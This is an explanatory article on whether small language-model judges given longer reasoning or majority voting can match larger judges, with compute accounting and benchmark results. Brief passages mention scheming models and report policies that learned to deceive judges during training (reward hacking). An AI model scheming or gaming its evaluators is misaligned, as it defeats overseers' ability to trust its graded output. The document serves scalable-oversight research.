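# Can extra thinking make up for a weaker evaluator?

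## The question and the terms it needs

Developers of large language models routinely use other language models to grade their models' output. The grader is often smaller and cheaper than the model it grades, and one way to strengthen it is to let it reason at length before it gives a grade. How much this can help matters for AI safety as well as for budgets, because many plans for supervising very capable AI systems rely on weaker evaluators, human or machine.

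Suppose a large model answers a graduate-level chemistry question with four options and writes half a page arguing for its answer. A much smaller model reads the question and the argument and has to decide whether the answer is right. It has no answer key and can't look anything up, but there is no limit on how long it can think. Can enough thinking make up for being worse at chemistry?

The *policy* is the model that produces the answers. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model's outputs are scored and training shifts the model towards those that scored well. The *judge* is the model or person that grades the policy's outputs. (Papers also call the policy a "generator" and the judge a "verifier", "evaluator" or "monitor".) *Judge capability* means how often the judge could solve the tasks it grades, given an ordinary amount of thinking. A rough proxy for it is the judge's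 size, which is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Researchers have tested judges from 0.6 billion parameters to well over 200 billion.

Language models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word. Many current models write out intermediate working before they answer, using what are called *reasoning tokens*. The *thinking budget* is all the computation that goes into one verdict. A developer can use it for a single long chain of reasoning, for *majority voting*, which takes the most common of several separate verdicts from the same judge, or for a mixture of the two. Budgets vary widely. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared judges limited to 10 tokens, enough for one word, with the same judges limited to 8,192. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), raising Google's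 Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof to about 10,400 increased the price of 200 gradings from $7.07 to $28.61.

A small judge that writes many tokens can use more computation than a large one that writes few. The computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the size of the model, so a judge with 4 billion parameters can write about eight tokens with the computation that a judge with 32 billion uses for one. A comparison is *compute-matched* when both judges use the same computation per verdict. If the small judge wins only by writing fifty times as much, the result is little help in deciding whether to prefer it.

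### Why developers want cheap judges

The most obvious reason to use a weaker evaluator is volume. When a judge provides the scores for reinforcement learning, it must score every answer the policy produces during training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained their policies on four machines with eight graphics processors each, and needed four more of these machines to run the reasoning judges. A full run took around 120 hours. They kept the judges to 8 billion parameters or fewer because larger ones required too much compute.

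Laddha and colleagues give the cost of grading *N* answers as *N*(α*B*<sub>in</sub> + β*B*), where *B*<sub>in</sub> is the length of what the judge reads, *B* the length of what it writes, and α and β the prices per token of each. *N* easily passes ten thousand, so small savings per verdict add up. In *DecomposeRL* (2026), a project that trains a model to verify claims, replacing a 32-billion-parameter judge with eight 400-million-parameter judges cut a training run from 240 GPU-hours to 48, after a one-off 24 hours to train the small judges. The resulting model's average score on the main evaluation fell from 86.3 to 85.8. The saving came from specialised training rather than longer thinking, but it shows what developers stand to gain from a smaller judge. A small judge can also run on a developer's own hardware, which keeps private data in-house and prevents an outside company from changing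 the judge without notice.

The remaining reason to use a weaker judge is trust. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) discusses the possibility of *scheming*, where a model performs well in training in order to gain power later. A developer worried about scheming would gain little from using a second copy of the same model as the judge, since a flaw in one copy is probably present in the other. An older and simpler model has a longer track record and is probably less capable of elaborate deception, so the developer has more reason to trust it, even though it is worse at the subject.

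Humans may end up in the same position as the small judge. The research field that studies this problem is called *scalable oversight*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Experiments with weak model judges often also simulate this situation. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, used weaker models as stand-ins for human judges.

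### Measuring a judge

Suppose a judge grades 100 answers, of which 80 are correct. The numbers below are invented.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The *true positive rate* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 72 out of 80, or 90%. The *true negative rate* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 5 out of 20, or 25%. *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 77 out of 100, or 77%, which is lower than the 80% a judge would score by accepting every answer.

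*Balanced accuracy* removes that illusion by averaging the two rates. The judge in the table gets 57.5%, and the judge that accepts everything gets 50%, the same as flipping a coin. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study of 15 models grading one another's answers, reports balanced accuracy for this reason, alongside the two separate rates. The separate rates matter because the two mistakes have different consequences. Rejecting a correct answer wastes good work, while accepting a wrong one marks an error as correct. A stronger policy also produces fewer wrong answers, so plain accuracy increasingly overrates a judge that accepts everything.

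### With and without the answer key

A *reference* is a known correct answer that the judge sees next to the policy's answer. It changes the judge's job almost completely. When the reference is a final answer, much of the work is checking whether the two answers are equivalent. Laddha and colleagues gave 16 small judges the question, the reference and a solution by another model, and asked for a verdict. The best of them, Microsoft's Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters, was right 89.55% of the time when limited to ten tokens.

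Grading is *reference-free* when the judge has no such key, which is the normal situation wherever people want a model's answer because they do not already have one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, offer a simple mathematical model of it. The judge works out its own answer, which is right with probability *c*, and accepts the policy's answer if the two match. On a question with *k* options:

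- it accepts a correct answer with probability *c*, so the true positive rate is *c*;
- it accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, which happens with probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1) if its mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options.

With four options and *c* = 0.6, the true positive rate is 60%, the true negative rate is about 87%, and balanced accuracy is about 73%. With *c* = 0.25, which is equivalent to guessing, balanced accuracy is 50%. These figures are upper limits, because models with similar training data tend to choose the same wrong option, and a judge that shares the policy's mistake will endorse it. Under these assumptions, extra thinking can help mainly by raising *c*.

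Chen and colleagues also tested something close to the chemistry case. They gave three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters up to about 16,000 tokens to assess answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A judge that guessed would score a random correct answer above a random wrong one half the time. The three small judges did so 47%, 48% and 55% of the time. A more capable judge, DeepSeek-V4-flash, did so 76% of the time with the same token limit. It could solve 73% of the questions itself, compared with 26% to 42% for the small judges. The test is small (198 answers in the main experiment, only 57 of them wrong), so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, the large token limit plainly did not make up for the weakness of these three judges.

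### Checking can be easier than solving

Chen and colleagues assume in their model that a judge has to re-solve the question, and they restrict the model to tasks where that is plausible. But checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. When the number is hundreds of digits long, multiplying the factors is still quick, but no known method finds them in reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A weak but patient judge can do this kind of checking well, whoever proposed the factors.

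Not every task is like that. In his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei compares how hard tasks are to check with how hard they are to do. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write. Wei also points out that preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good test cases do much the same for code.

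Suppose the policy's answer states, without citing a source, that two towns signed a trade agreement in the spring of 1412. The judge can't check this by calculation. If it doesn't know the fact, it can use ten thousand tokens reasoning about which dates are plausible and still have to guess. A wrong guess here is a *knowledge-bound* error. A *reasoning-bound* error is one the judge could have avoided by working longer on what it knows and sees. The chemistry question involves both kinds. The judge can find a wrong unit or a bad step in the algebra by inspecting the answer, but it may not catch a misremembered property of a compound.

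Alignment researchers disagree about how common easy-to-check tasks are. The forum post *my ai model delta compared to christiano* challenges the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's view that checking is generally easier than producing. One example in the discussion is a shopper who wants the fridge that best serves their own long-term values. Nobody has stated this problem precisely enough for an answer to be checked.

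### Three claims that need separate evidence

The claim that thinking can make up for a weaker judge may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The most modest version of the claim is that a small judge with a large thinking budget matches a larger judge on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers with known labels. Such results are fairly easy to find. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, Qwen3-4B was right 87.81% of the time and Qwen3-14B 87.93%. But both had the answer key, and the smaller model had already reached 87.56% with ten tokens, so the extra thinking added very little. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) ran a more relevant test, in which judges chose the best of several candidate answers. Reasoning judges choosing among 8 candidates matched or beat direct-scoring judges choosing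 among 64, with less computation overall. This is good evidence that reasoning can be an efficient use of computation, but it does not settle what happens when the candidates come from a model much more capable than the judge.

A bolder version says that the judge reliably grades a policy stronger than itself. Benchmark accuracy can mislead here, because it depends on whose answers the benchmark contains. Zhou and colleagues had one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, grade mathematics solutions without a reference. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Same judge, same subject, and yet it let through about five in six of the stronger model's errors. (The judge also had more than twice as many parameters as the policy that fooled it, a reminder of how rough a proxy size is.)

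Oversight plans most need a still stronger claim, that the judge stays reliable when developers train the policy on its verdicts or use those verdicts to select which outputs or models to keep. A benchmark is fixed, but a policy changes during training, and any kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts earns reward and becomes more frequent. Liu and colleagues found that their judges' scores on a fixed test did not accurately reflect how useful the judges were in training, and that policies trained with reasoning judges learned to produce outputs that also deceived other, stronger judges. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, likewise report that a judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its reliability during training, and that adding reasoning helped one judge and hurt another. Kenton and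 colleagues say that their experiments provide no direct evidence about training, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether a judge that passes their screening test would stay reliable under sustained optimization against it.

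## What extra thinking does to a verdict

Suppose the small judge has to grade a forty-line calculation. It might drop a minus sign while checking line 12. The case might be so close that it accepts the answer on one reading and rejects it on the next. Or it might judge the general argument plausible and never closely check line 31, where the error is.

Extra computation can help with all of these, but a developer has to choose how to use it. A longer chain of reasoning lets the judge recheck line 12 and catch its own mistake. Taking a vote over several verdicts reduces the effect of the judge's inconsistency. Checking each line separately makes the judge look at line 31. Voting is the easiest of the three to analyse, because its effect follows from a short formula.

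### The mathematics of voting

Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the probability that a single verdict on item *i* is right, where an item is one answer that the judge grades. This probability usually lies somewhere between 0 and 1, because language models choose their tokens partly at random and may reason differently each time they read the same answer. If the judge gives an odd number *k* of verdicts and the majority decides, the majority is right with probability

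*P*<sub>k</sub> = Σ C(*k*, *j*) *p*<sub>i</sub><sup>*j*</sup> (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>*k*−*j*</sup>, summed over *j* from (*k* + 1)/2 to *k*,

where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* verdicts out of *k*. The sum adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half of the verdicts are right. With three verdicts it comes to *p*<sup>3</sup> + 3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*), which turns 0.8 into 0.896 and 0.3 into 0.216. With more verdicts the share of right ones settles ever closer to *p*<sub>i</sub>. So the accuracy of the majority tends to 1 if *p*<sub>i</sub> is above one half and to 0 if it is below.

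Take an invented judge for which *p*<sub>i</sub> is 0.8 on 80% of items and 0.3 on the remaining 20%.

| Verdicts per item | Right on the easier 80% | Right on the harder 20% | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 76.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 9.9% | 80.4% |
| 13 | 99.3% | 6.2% | 80.7% |
| Infinitely many | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

As votes are added, accuracy approaches the share of items on which the judge leans the right way, here 80%. It briefly rises above 80% because a few majorities on the harder items are still right by chance, then falls back. Past thirteen votes, accuracy on the easier items can barely improve, while accuracy on the harder ones is still falling.

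*Noise* is the variation between one verdict and the next. *Systematic error* is a lean towards the wrong verdict that persists however many times the judge is asked. Voting removes the noise, but where there is systematic error it makes the judge return the wrong verdict more consistently. The same holds with more than two options, though *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the right option then only has to be the most probable one.

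Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found a real curve of this shape. Their judges read records of coding agents at work, averaging about 49,000 tokens, and decided whether the agent had met a particular requirement. At its best, voting raised the balanced accuracy of five of the six judges by 0.6 to 4.5 points, with most of the gain usually coming from the first three to five votes. The sixth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, gained 0.6 points with three votes, but with nine it scored 3.6 points lower than with a single verdict.

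This judge leaned the right way on 80.2% of the requirements and the wrong way on 19.8%, a split very close to the invented one. On the second group a single verdict was right 10.5% of the time and a seven-vote majority 2.4%. (The researchers sorted the requirements with the same nine verdicts that they then counted, which exaggerates the contrast a little, and the test covered only about 170 requirements.)

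### Why repeated votes are not independent evidence

The judge in the table is right 70% of the time on average, and nine votes raise its accuracy to 80.4%. The formula gives 90% for nine votes when *p* = 0.7, and approaches 100% as votes are added, but it applies to one item at a time, and this judge doesn't have a 70% chance of being right on any item.

The calculation goes wrong because one mistake on an item makes another more likely. The invented judge is wrong on 30% of its first verdicts. When its first verdict on an item is wrong, the chance that the item is one of the harder ones rises from 20% to about 47%, and the chance that the second verdict is also wrong rises from 30% to about 43%. All the votes come from a model with the same training, knowledge gaps and reading habits, so repeated votes show precisely which verdict the model tends to give but add little evidence about whether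 that verdict is correct.

A stable verdict can still be wrong. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single verdict matched the majority of fifty verdicts 86.6% of the time, and it took eleven votes on average to match it 95% of the time. These figures are useful to a developer who wants repeatable grades, but a judge that was consistently wrong could score just as well.

A developer can find out cheaply whether voting is worth paying for by collecting two verdicts on each of a set of items with known answers, as Liu (2026) proposes in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*. If the share of items with exactly one correct verdict is more than double the share with two wrong verdicts, three votes will be more accurate than one on average, provided that the sample is large enough to trust both figures. The invented judge meets this condition, with shares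 of 34% and 13%. Liu also proves that moving from one vote to three can change accuracy by at most half the rate at which two verdicts disagree.

That limit can be very tight. On a yes/no task about whether a sentence answers a question, Qwen2.5-7B contradicted itself on only about 0.6% of items at a low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, so voting could change almost none of its verdicts. On another task, Liu raised the temperature of Llama 3.1-8B from 0.2 to 2.0. Its single verdicts became less accurate, and its gain from five votes rose from slightly below zero to 2.57 points. A large gain from voting may therefore just mean that the judge was noisy.

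Using different models as voters helps somewhat, but they share many mistakes too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges with an average accuracy of around 68% reached 72.0% by majority vote, compared with the roughly 94% predicted if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten judges was worth about 3.5 independent ones. The most accurate judges in that study shared more of their errors, both within and across companies. The best panels mixed frontier models with openly available ones.

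### Where small judges are noisy

Small judges are least consistent when the things they compare are nearly equal. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) studied six small judges, four of them with known sizes between 3 and 14 billion parameters, a range they chose because they expected noise to matter most there. The judges compared pairs of texts, either for how easy a student would find them or for their quality as school essays. The true order came from human ratings.

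The study is based on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each text *i* a strength θ<sub>i</sub> and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub>−θ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>). Two texts of equal strength each win half the time, while a gap of 3 gives the stronger one a 95% chance of winning. Under this model, a judge should flip often on close pairs, so those flips are weak evidence about its quality, but a flip on a pair that humans rate far apart is a mistake.

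Brocai and Becker showed each pair of texts twice, with the order reversed, and counted how often the judge picked the same text both times. On the readability task, Ministral-3-3B was consistent on 70% of the closest quarter of pairs and 92% of the most distant quarter. Gemma-3-12B was consistent on 57% and 96%. Yet Gemma-3-12B's ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with the human ranking, the highest of the six. Each text takes part in many comparisons, so errors on close pairs largely average out. Across the judges and tasks, consistency on distant pairs correlated strongly with ranking accuracy (0.90), while consistency on close pairs predicted it poorly.

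This is encouraging for using a small judge to rank many texts, but less so for judging a single answer, since there are no other comparisons to average over.

The flips were also less random than they look. Brocai and Becker ran the four judges of known size without any randomness, so the same prompt would always have produced the same verdict, and only the order of the texts changed. When Gemma-3-12B contradicted itself on readability, it had picked whichever text came first 99% of the time. A hundred votes with the texts in one order would have repeated that bias, whereas one vote in each order turns it into a tie. Voting can only average out what varies between the votes, so it helps to vary whatever should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers.

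Some biases survive this because they concern the answer itself. A judge that favors long answers will favor them in either position. Greater capability doesn't reliably remove such biases. *CyclicJudge* (2026) separated random noise in judges' scores from the fixed offsets between judges, and found that the noise shrank as models became more capable but the offsets did not. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), twelve tests of bias made the median 2026 language-model judge change 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

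### How longer reasoning can lift the ceiling

A longer chain of reasoning can change the judge's opinion of an item, whereas voting only samples that opinion repeatedly. With more tokens, the judge can redo a calculation instead of going by how the answer looks, test the claim on a simple case, or notice that two lines contradict each other. Each can raise *p*<sub>i</sub> itself.

Suppose longer reasoning raised *p*<sub>i</sub> from 0.3 to 0.6 on half of the invented judge's harder items and changed nothing else. The accuracy of a single verdict would rise only from 70% to 73%. But the judge would now be right more often than not on 90% of items, so the ceiling for voting would rise from 80% to 90%, and nine votes would reach about 87%. Reasoning and voting can thus work together, because voting raises accuracy on the items that reasoning has moved above 0.5.

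In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3 models to pick the better of two answers using a quick verdict, a combination of several quick verdicts, or a chain of reasoning. The results below are for the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a standard test for judges, with the computation relative to one quick verdict in brackets.

| Judge | One quick verdict | Combined quick verdicts | One reasoned verdict |
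|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.5% | 52.1% (3.0×) | 70.3% (4.3×) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.8% | 65.7% (3.0×) | 86.9% (2.9×) |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.1% | 77.8% (3.0×) | 96.1% (2.5×) |

For the two larger judges, reasoning raised accuracy by about 20 points and used less compute than combining several quick verdicts. Combining verdicts barely changed accuracy, most likely because the quick verdicts were mostly wrong in the same way each time. But reasoning doesn't always make a judge reliable. On a set of subtler comparisons, it raised the 0.6-billion-parameter judge's score only from 44.5% to 46.6%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

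*Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same contrast on much harder material, open-ended mathematics in which the judge had to assess every step. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20B from low to high lifted its score from 59.7 to 70.9 out of 100, while sampling many low-effort verdicts brought no substantial gain. The paper's explanation is that each step needs sustained attention, which many rushed judgments can't replace.

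Voting does better in *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), where judges ranked answers by how well they followed instructions. The score is a correlation with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When GLM-4.6 checked one requirement at a time, reasoning raised its score from 0.284 to 0.422, and a vote over seven reasoned verdicts raised it to 0.484. When it compared whole answers in pairs, reasoning added only 0.017 and seven votes added another 0.034. Comparing whole answers may be noisier, which would give voting more errors to correct. But each extra vote requires another full chain of reasoning, and nine votes did no better than seven.

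Longer reasoning sometimes makes a verdict worse, because it can lead a judge to abandon a right answer. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) cites tests in which more reasoning effort left accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 settings, though the models were carrying out tasks rather than judging.

### Checking each step separately

A judge that reads a long solution in one go may reason for thousands of tokens without checking the line that decides whether the solution is correct. Checking each step separately prevents this because every step gets some of the tokens. Mathematics benchmarks such as ProcessBench test a similar skill by requiring the judge to find the first wrong step.

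Peng and colleagues had judges check a long record of a coding agent's work against either one requirement per call or several at once. With five requirements per call, balanced accuracy fell by 25.8 points for Seed 2.0 Pro and 35.4 points for GLM-5.1. On research reports, which averaged only about 7,000 tokens, the losses were mostly small, and one judge improved. Checking requirements separately seems to matter most when the evidence is scattered through a long text.

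Wen and colleagues also found that their judges did better with separate checks. GLM-4.6 scored 0.422 when it checked requirements one by one and 0.270 when it compared whole answers. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.238 and 0.054, respectively. Some of that advantage came from the hand-corrected checklist, which told the judge what to look for. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) combines splitting the evaluation into criteria, repeating it and using a finer scale than pass or fail, and reports that each can improve the judge.

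A proof is harder to split than a list of requirements, however. Whether line 31 is correct may depend on a definition in line 4, so the judge needs to see the earlier lines even when it is checking only one. Small error rates on single steps also compound over a long solution. And every step can be valid while the solution answers a different question from the one the user asked, which a judge will notice only if it also reads the whole solution.

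## Small judges with large budgets against larger judges

A developer who wants better verdicts can let a small judge think longer or switch to a larger judge that thinks less. Researchers often report that the small judge does better, but they don't always give both judges the same amount of compute, so it helps to work out how much compute each verdict takes.

### Counting the computation in a verdict

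For every token it processes, a language model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The computation for one verdict is therefore about

*C* ≈ 2 × *P* × *T*,

where *P* is the number of active parameters and *T* the number of tokens that the judge reads and writes. A vote over *k* verdicts costs about *k* times as much. (The formula ignores the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, so it underestimates the cost of very long chains of reasoning.)

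The word "active" matters because many large models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them per token. It takes up far more memory than an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, but needs only slightly more computation per token. Comparing judges by total size therefore greatly overstates how much computation a model like this needs.

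Judges also use compute to read their input. Laddha and colleagues estimate that a 10-token verdict takes nearly 800 times less compute than an 8,192-token one, but that figure assumes reading takes almost none. If the question, reference and solution take up 500 tokens, the quick judge processes 510 tokens and the slow one at most 8,692, or 17 times as many.

A 32-billion-parameter judge that is said to beat a 72-billion-parameter one may use far more computation. Suppose the larger judge is a *process reward model*, which is trained to score each step of a solution directly, without writing out any reasoning. If the problem and solution total 800 tokens, it only reads those 800 tokens. The smaller judge reads the same text and writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, which takes about 1.6 times as much computation. Doing this 60 times takes more than 90 times as much computation as running the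 larger judge once. The token counts are invented, but the number of calls comes from a real experiment.

### Finding the first wrong step

*Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* tests judges on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematics solutions averaging 7.56 steps each. The judge has to find the first wrong step, if there is one, without a reference. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the judge misses an error or flags a correct step.

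The researchers tried four ways of using a reasoning model as the judge. It could read the whole solution once, read it eight times and vote, check each step in a separate call, or check each step several times and vote on each.

| Judge | One reading | Vote over 8 readings | Separate steps | Separate steps with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
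| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

In the final column, all three 32-billion-parameter judges score higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model that scored 78.3, although none of them was trained as a judge. This is useful to a developer who has no labelled data for training one. But the scores in that column take about 60 calls per solution, assuming eight votes per step as in the voting-only test. With a single reading, where the budgets are much closer, all three judges score lower than the process reward model.

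The first two rows give the fairest comparison of model size, because both models learned to reason from the outputs of the same larger model, DeepSeek-R1. With eight readings, the 7-billion-parameter judge uses about 1.75 times the computation of a single reading by the 32-billion-parameter judge, if their chains of reasoning are equally long. The smaller judge scores 60.9 and the larger one 75.5. Checking the steps separately uses about the same amount of computation and raises the smaller judge's score to 64.8, which is still more than 10 points behind.

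With about 60 calls, the small judge averages 73.7. That is still 1.8 points below the larger judge's score from a single reading, and it takes around 13 times as much computation. The one exception is Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions, where the small judge scored 70.4 and the larger one 67.7. The larger judge pulled ahead again, scoring 80.3, when it used the same method.

Specialised training improved a small judge with far less computation per solution than repeated calls required. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, scored 73.5 by reading each solution once, almost the same as the 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored with 60 calls. Training also explains why the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 75.5 in one reading, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had no special training in long reasoning, scored 61.2. Parameter counts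 are therefore a poor guide for comparing judges with different kinds of training.

### Better judging or more answers

A developer can also use a judge to pick the best of several answers (*best-of-N* selection). The compute budget then has to cover both the policy generating the answers and the judge evaluating them. A judge that makes better choices may need fewer answers to choose from, and the compute this saves can be used for the judge's reasoning.

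In *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, reasoning judges choosing among 8 answers kept up with direct judges choosing among 64. The scores are averages over three policies' answers to questions from seven benchmarks in mathematics, code and science.

| Judge | Answers to choose from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 38.2 |
| Direct judge, 27B | 64 | 45.4 |
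| Process reward model, 72B | 8 | 48.2 |
| Process reward model, 72B | 64 | 50.6 |
| Reasoning judge, 7B | 8 | 50.1 |
| Reasoning judge, 32B | 8 | 52.0 |

The reasoning judges in the table assessed each step separately and the answer as a whole, then averaged the two scores.

Whether the budgets match depends on how long the answers and evaluations are. If a 7-billion-parameter policy writes answers of 1,000 tokens, generating 64 answers and having the 72-billion-parameter model read them all takes as much compute as generating 8 and having the 32-billion-parameter judge process about 19,500 tokens on each. That judge makes roughly 11 calls per answer, one for each step and one for the whole, which leaves nearly 1,800 tokens per call. That is tight, especially as another 72-billion-parameter model first had to divide each answer into steps. The 7-billion-parameter judge could process about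 89,000 tokens per answer with the same compute, so using it on 8 answers probably takes much less compute than the setup with 64, and it scores only half a point less.

This is the best evidence in the study for small judges with large budgets. The 32-billion-parameter judge's lead of 1.4 points is less convincing, because the researchers' statistical check gives a range of 47.6 to 55.6 for its best-of-8 score.

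Part of the advantage comes from a weakness in the direct judges. The paper writes a judge's score for an answer *x* as

*E*(*x*) = *u*(*x*) + δ(*x*),

where *u* is the answer's true quality and δ the judge's error. The judge picks the answer with the highest *E*. Each additional answer is another chance to find a good one, but also another chance to find a bad one with a large positive error. One 8-billion-parameter process reward model raised the average from 38.2 to 40.2 when it chose between 2 answers, and dragged it down to 35.5 when it chose among 64. The developer would have done better to take the first answer every time. A judge with smaller errors can keep benefiting from more answers for longer.

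But the small judges here were not weak in the way that matters for oversight. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter judge solved 85.5% itself in one attempt, while Llama-3.1-70B, one of the policies it graded, solved 26.8%. The judge was far more capable at the task despite having a tenth of the parameters, so its success shows how well a strong reasoner can judge a weaker policy's answers. The chemistry judge in the opening example has to grade a policy stronger than itself.

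The study also covers subjects in which recall matters more. On 500 questions each from economics, engineering and law, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge averaged 58.3% when choosing among 8 answers, while the 72-billion-parameter process reward model averaged 53.3% when choosing among 64. Process reward models are usually trained on mathematics alone, so this was a difficult test for the larger judge. On law questions answered by Llama-3.1-70B, however, the reasoning judge reached 47.5%, behind the process reward model at 48.0% and a 27-billion-parameter direct judge with broader training at 51.0%.

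### Thirty-two votes against a much larger model

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares votes and model size more directly. It introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a family of judges built from models with 16 to 671 billion parameters. Given a question and several answers, the judge first writes criteria for that question, then criticises the answers and gives each a score from 1 to 10.

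The judge votes by repeating the whole process and adding up the scores. This keeps more information than counting the rounds each answer won, because the total reflects how strong each preference was. The researchers also shuffle the answers each time to counter position bias.

On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 86.0 with one verdict, 87.7 with 8 votes and 88.5 with 32. The 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4 with one verdict. The paper concludes that extra computation during judging can do better than a larger model.

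The small judge used about 23 times as much computation as the large judge to reach that tie, if their verdicts are equally long. The large judge is a version of DeepSeek-V3 with about 37 billion active parameters, so the ratio is 32 × 27 / 37. Even with 8 votes, the small judge used nearly 6 times as much computation as the large one and scored 0.7 points lower. A developer with enough memory to hold the larger model would get the same accuracy from it with a small fraction of the computation.

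The two judges were also trained differently. The researchers trained the 27-billion-parameter model on about 1.25 million examples, then used reinforcement learning on another 237,000. For lack of resources, they trained every larger model on only 50,000 examples and skipped reinforcement learning. The 27-billion-parameter judge before reinforcement learning is a fairer comparison, though it was still trained on more examples. It scored 84.5 with one verdict and 85.3 with 8 votes, more than 3 points below the 671-billion-parameter judge. But its 8-vote score equaled that of another large version, built on a model with 236 billion parameters in total.

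Voting helped much less on questions with checkable answers. The PPE Correctness benchmark tests whether a judge can tell a correct answer from a wrong one in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. The 27-billion-parameter judge scored 59.8% with one verdict and 60.4% with 32 votes. (It scored 91.6% when it was shown the correct answer.) On the programming questions, it scored 50.1% with one verdict and 49.9% with 32, no better than guessing.

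A simpler judge did better on these questions. The researchers trained another model from the same 27-billion-parameter base to output a single number for each answer, with no written criticism. It scored 66.7% on PPE Correctness, more than 6 points above the judge with 32 votes, and 68.8% on the programming questions, which the other judge could not match even by writing 32 critiques. It did worse on RewardBench (81.7) and much worse on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, so it wasn't the better judge overall.

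In the same paper, Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes very long chains of reasoning, on only 300 questions because of the cost. It scored 95.6 on the reasoning part of RewardBench, the highest of any judge in the comparison, but only 73.3 on the safety part, where the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM scored 88.0 with one verdict. With so few questions, small differences mean little, but the gap of nearly 15 points on safety is harder to dismiss. It suggests that long reasoning helps most when the verdict depends on working something out.

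### When the larger judge stays ahead

Voting looks less useful for judging instruction-following. When Wen and colleagues had models check each requirement separately, Qwen3-32B scored 0.285 with one reasoned verdict per requirement and at most 0.298 with up to nine. GLM-4.6, a larger model, scored 0.422 with reasoning and no voting. Without reasoning, it scored 0.284, almost the same as Qwen3-32B with one reasoned verdict.

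Both models were good at recognising requirements that an answer had met, with F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.88. They differed more in noticing violations, where Qwen3-32B scored 0.34, GLM-4.6 0.53 and human annotators 0.74. Voting can't recover violations that a judge usually overlooks. GLM-4.6 also gained more from voting (reaching 0.484), so the gap between the two judges widened as their budgets grew.

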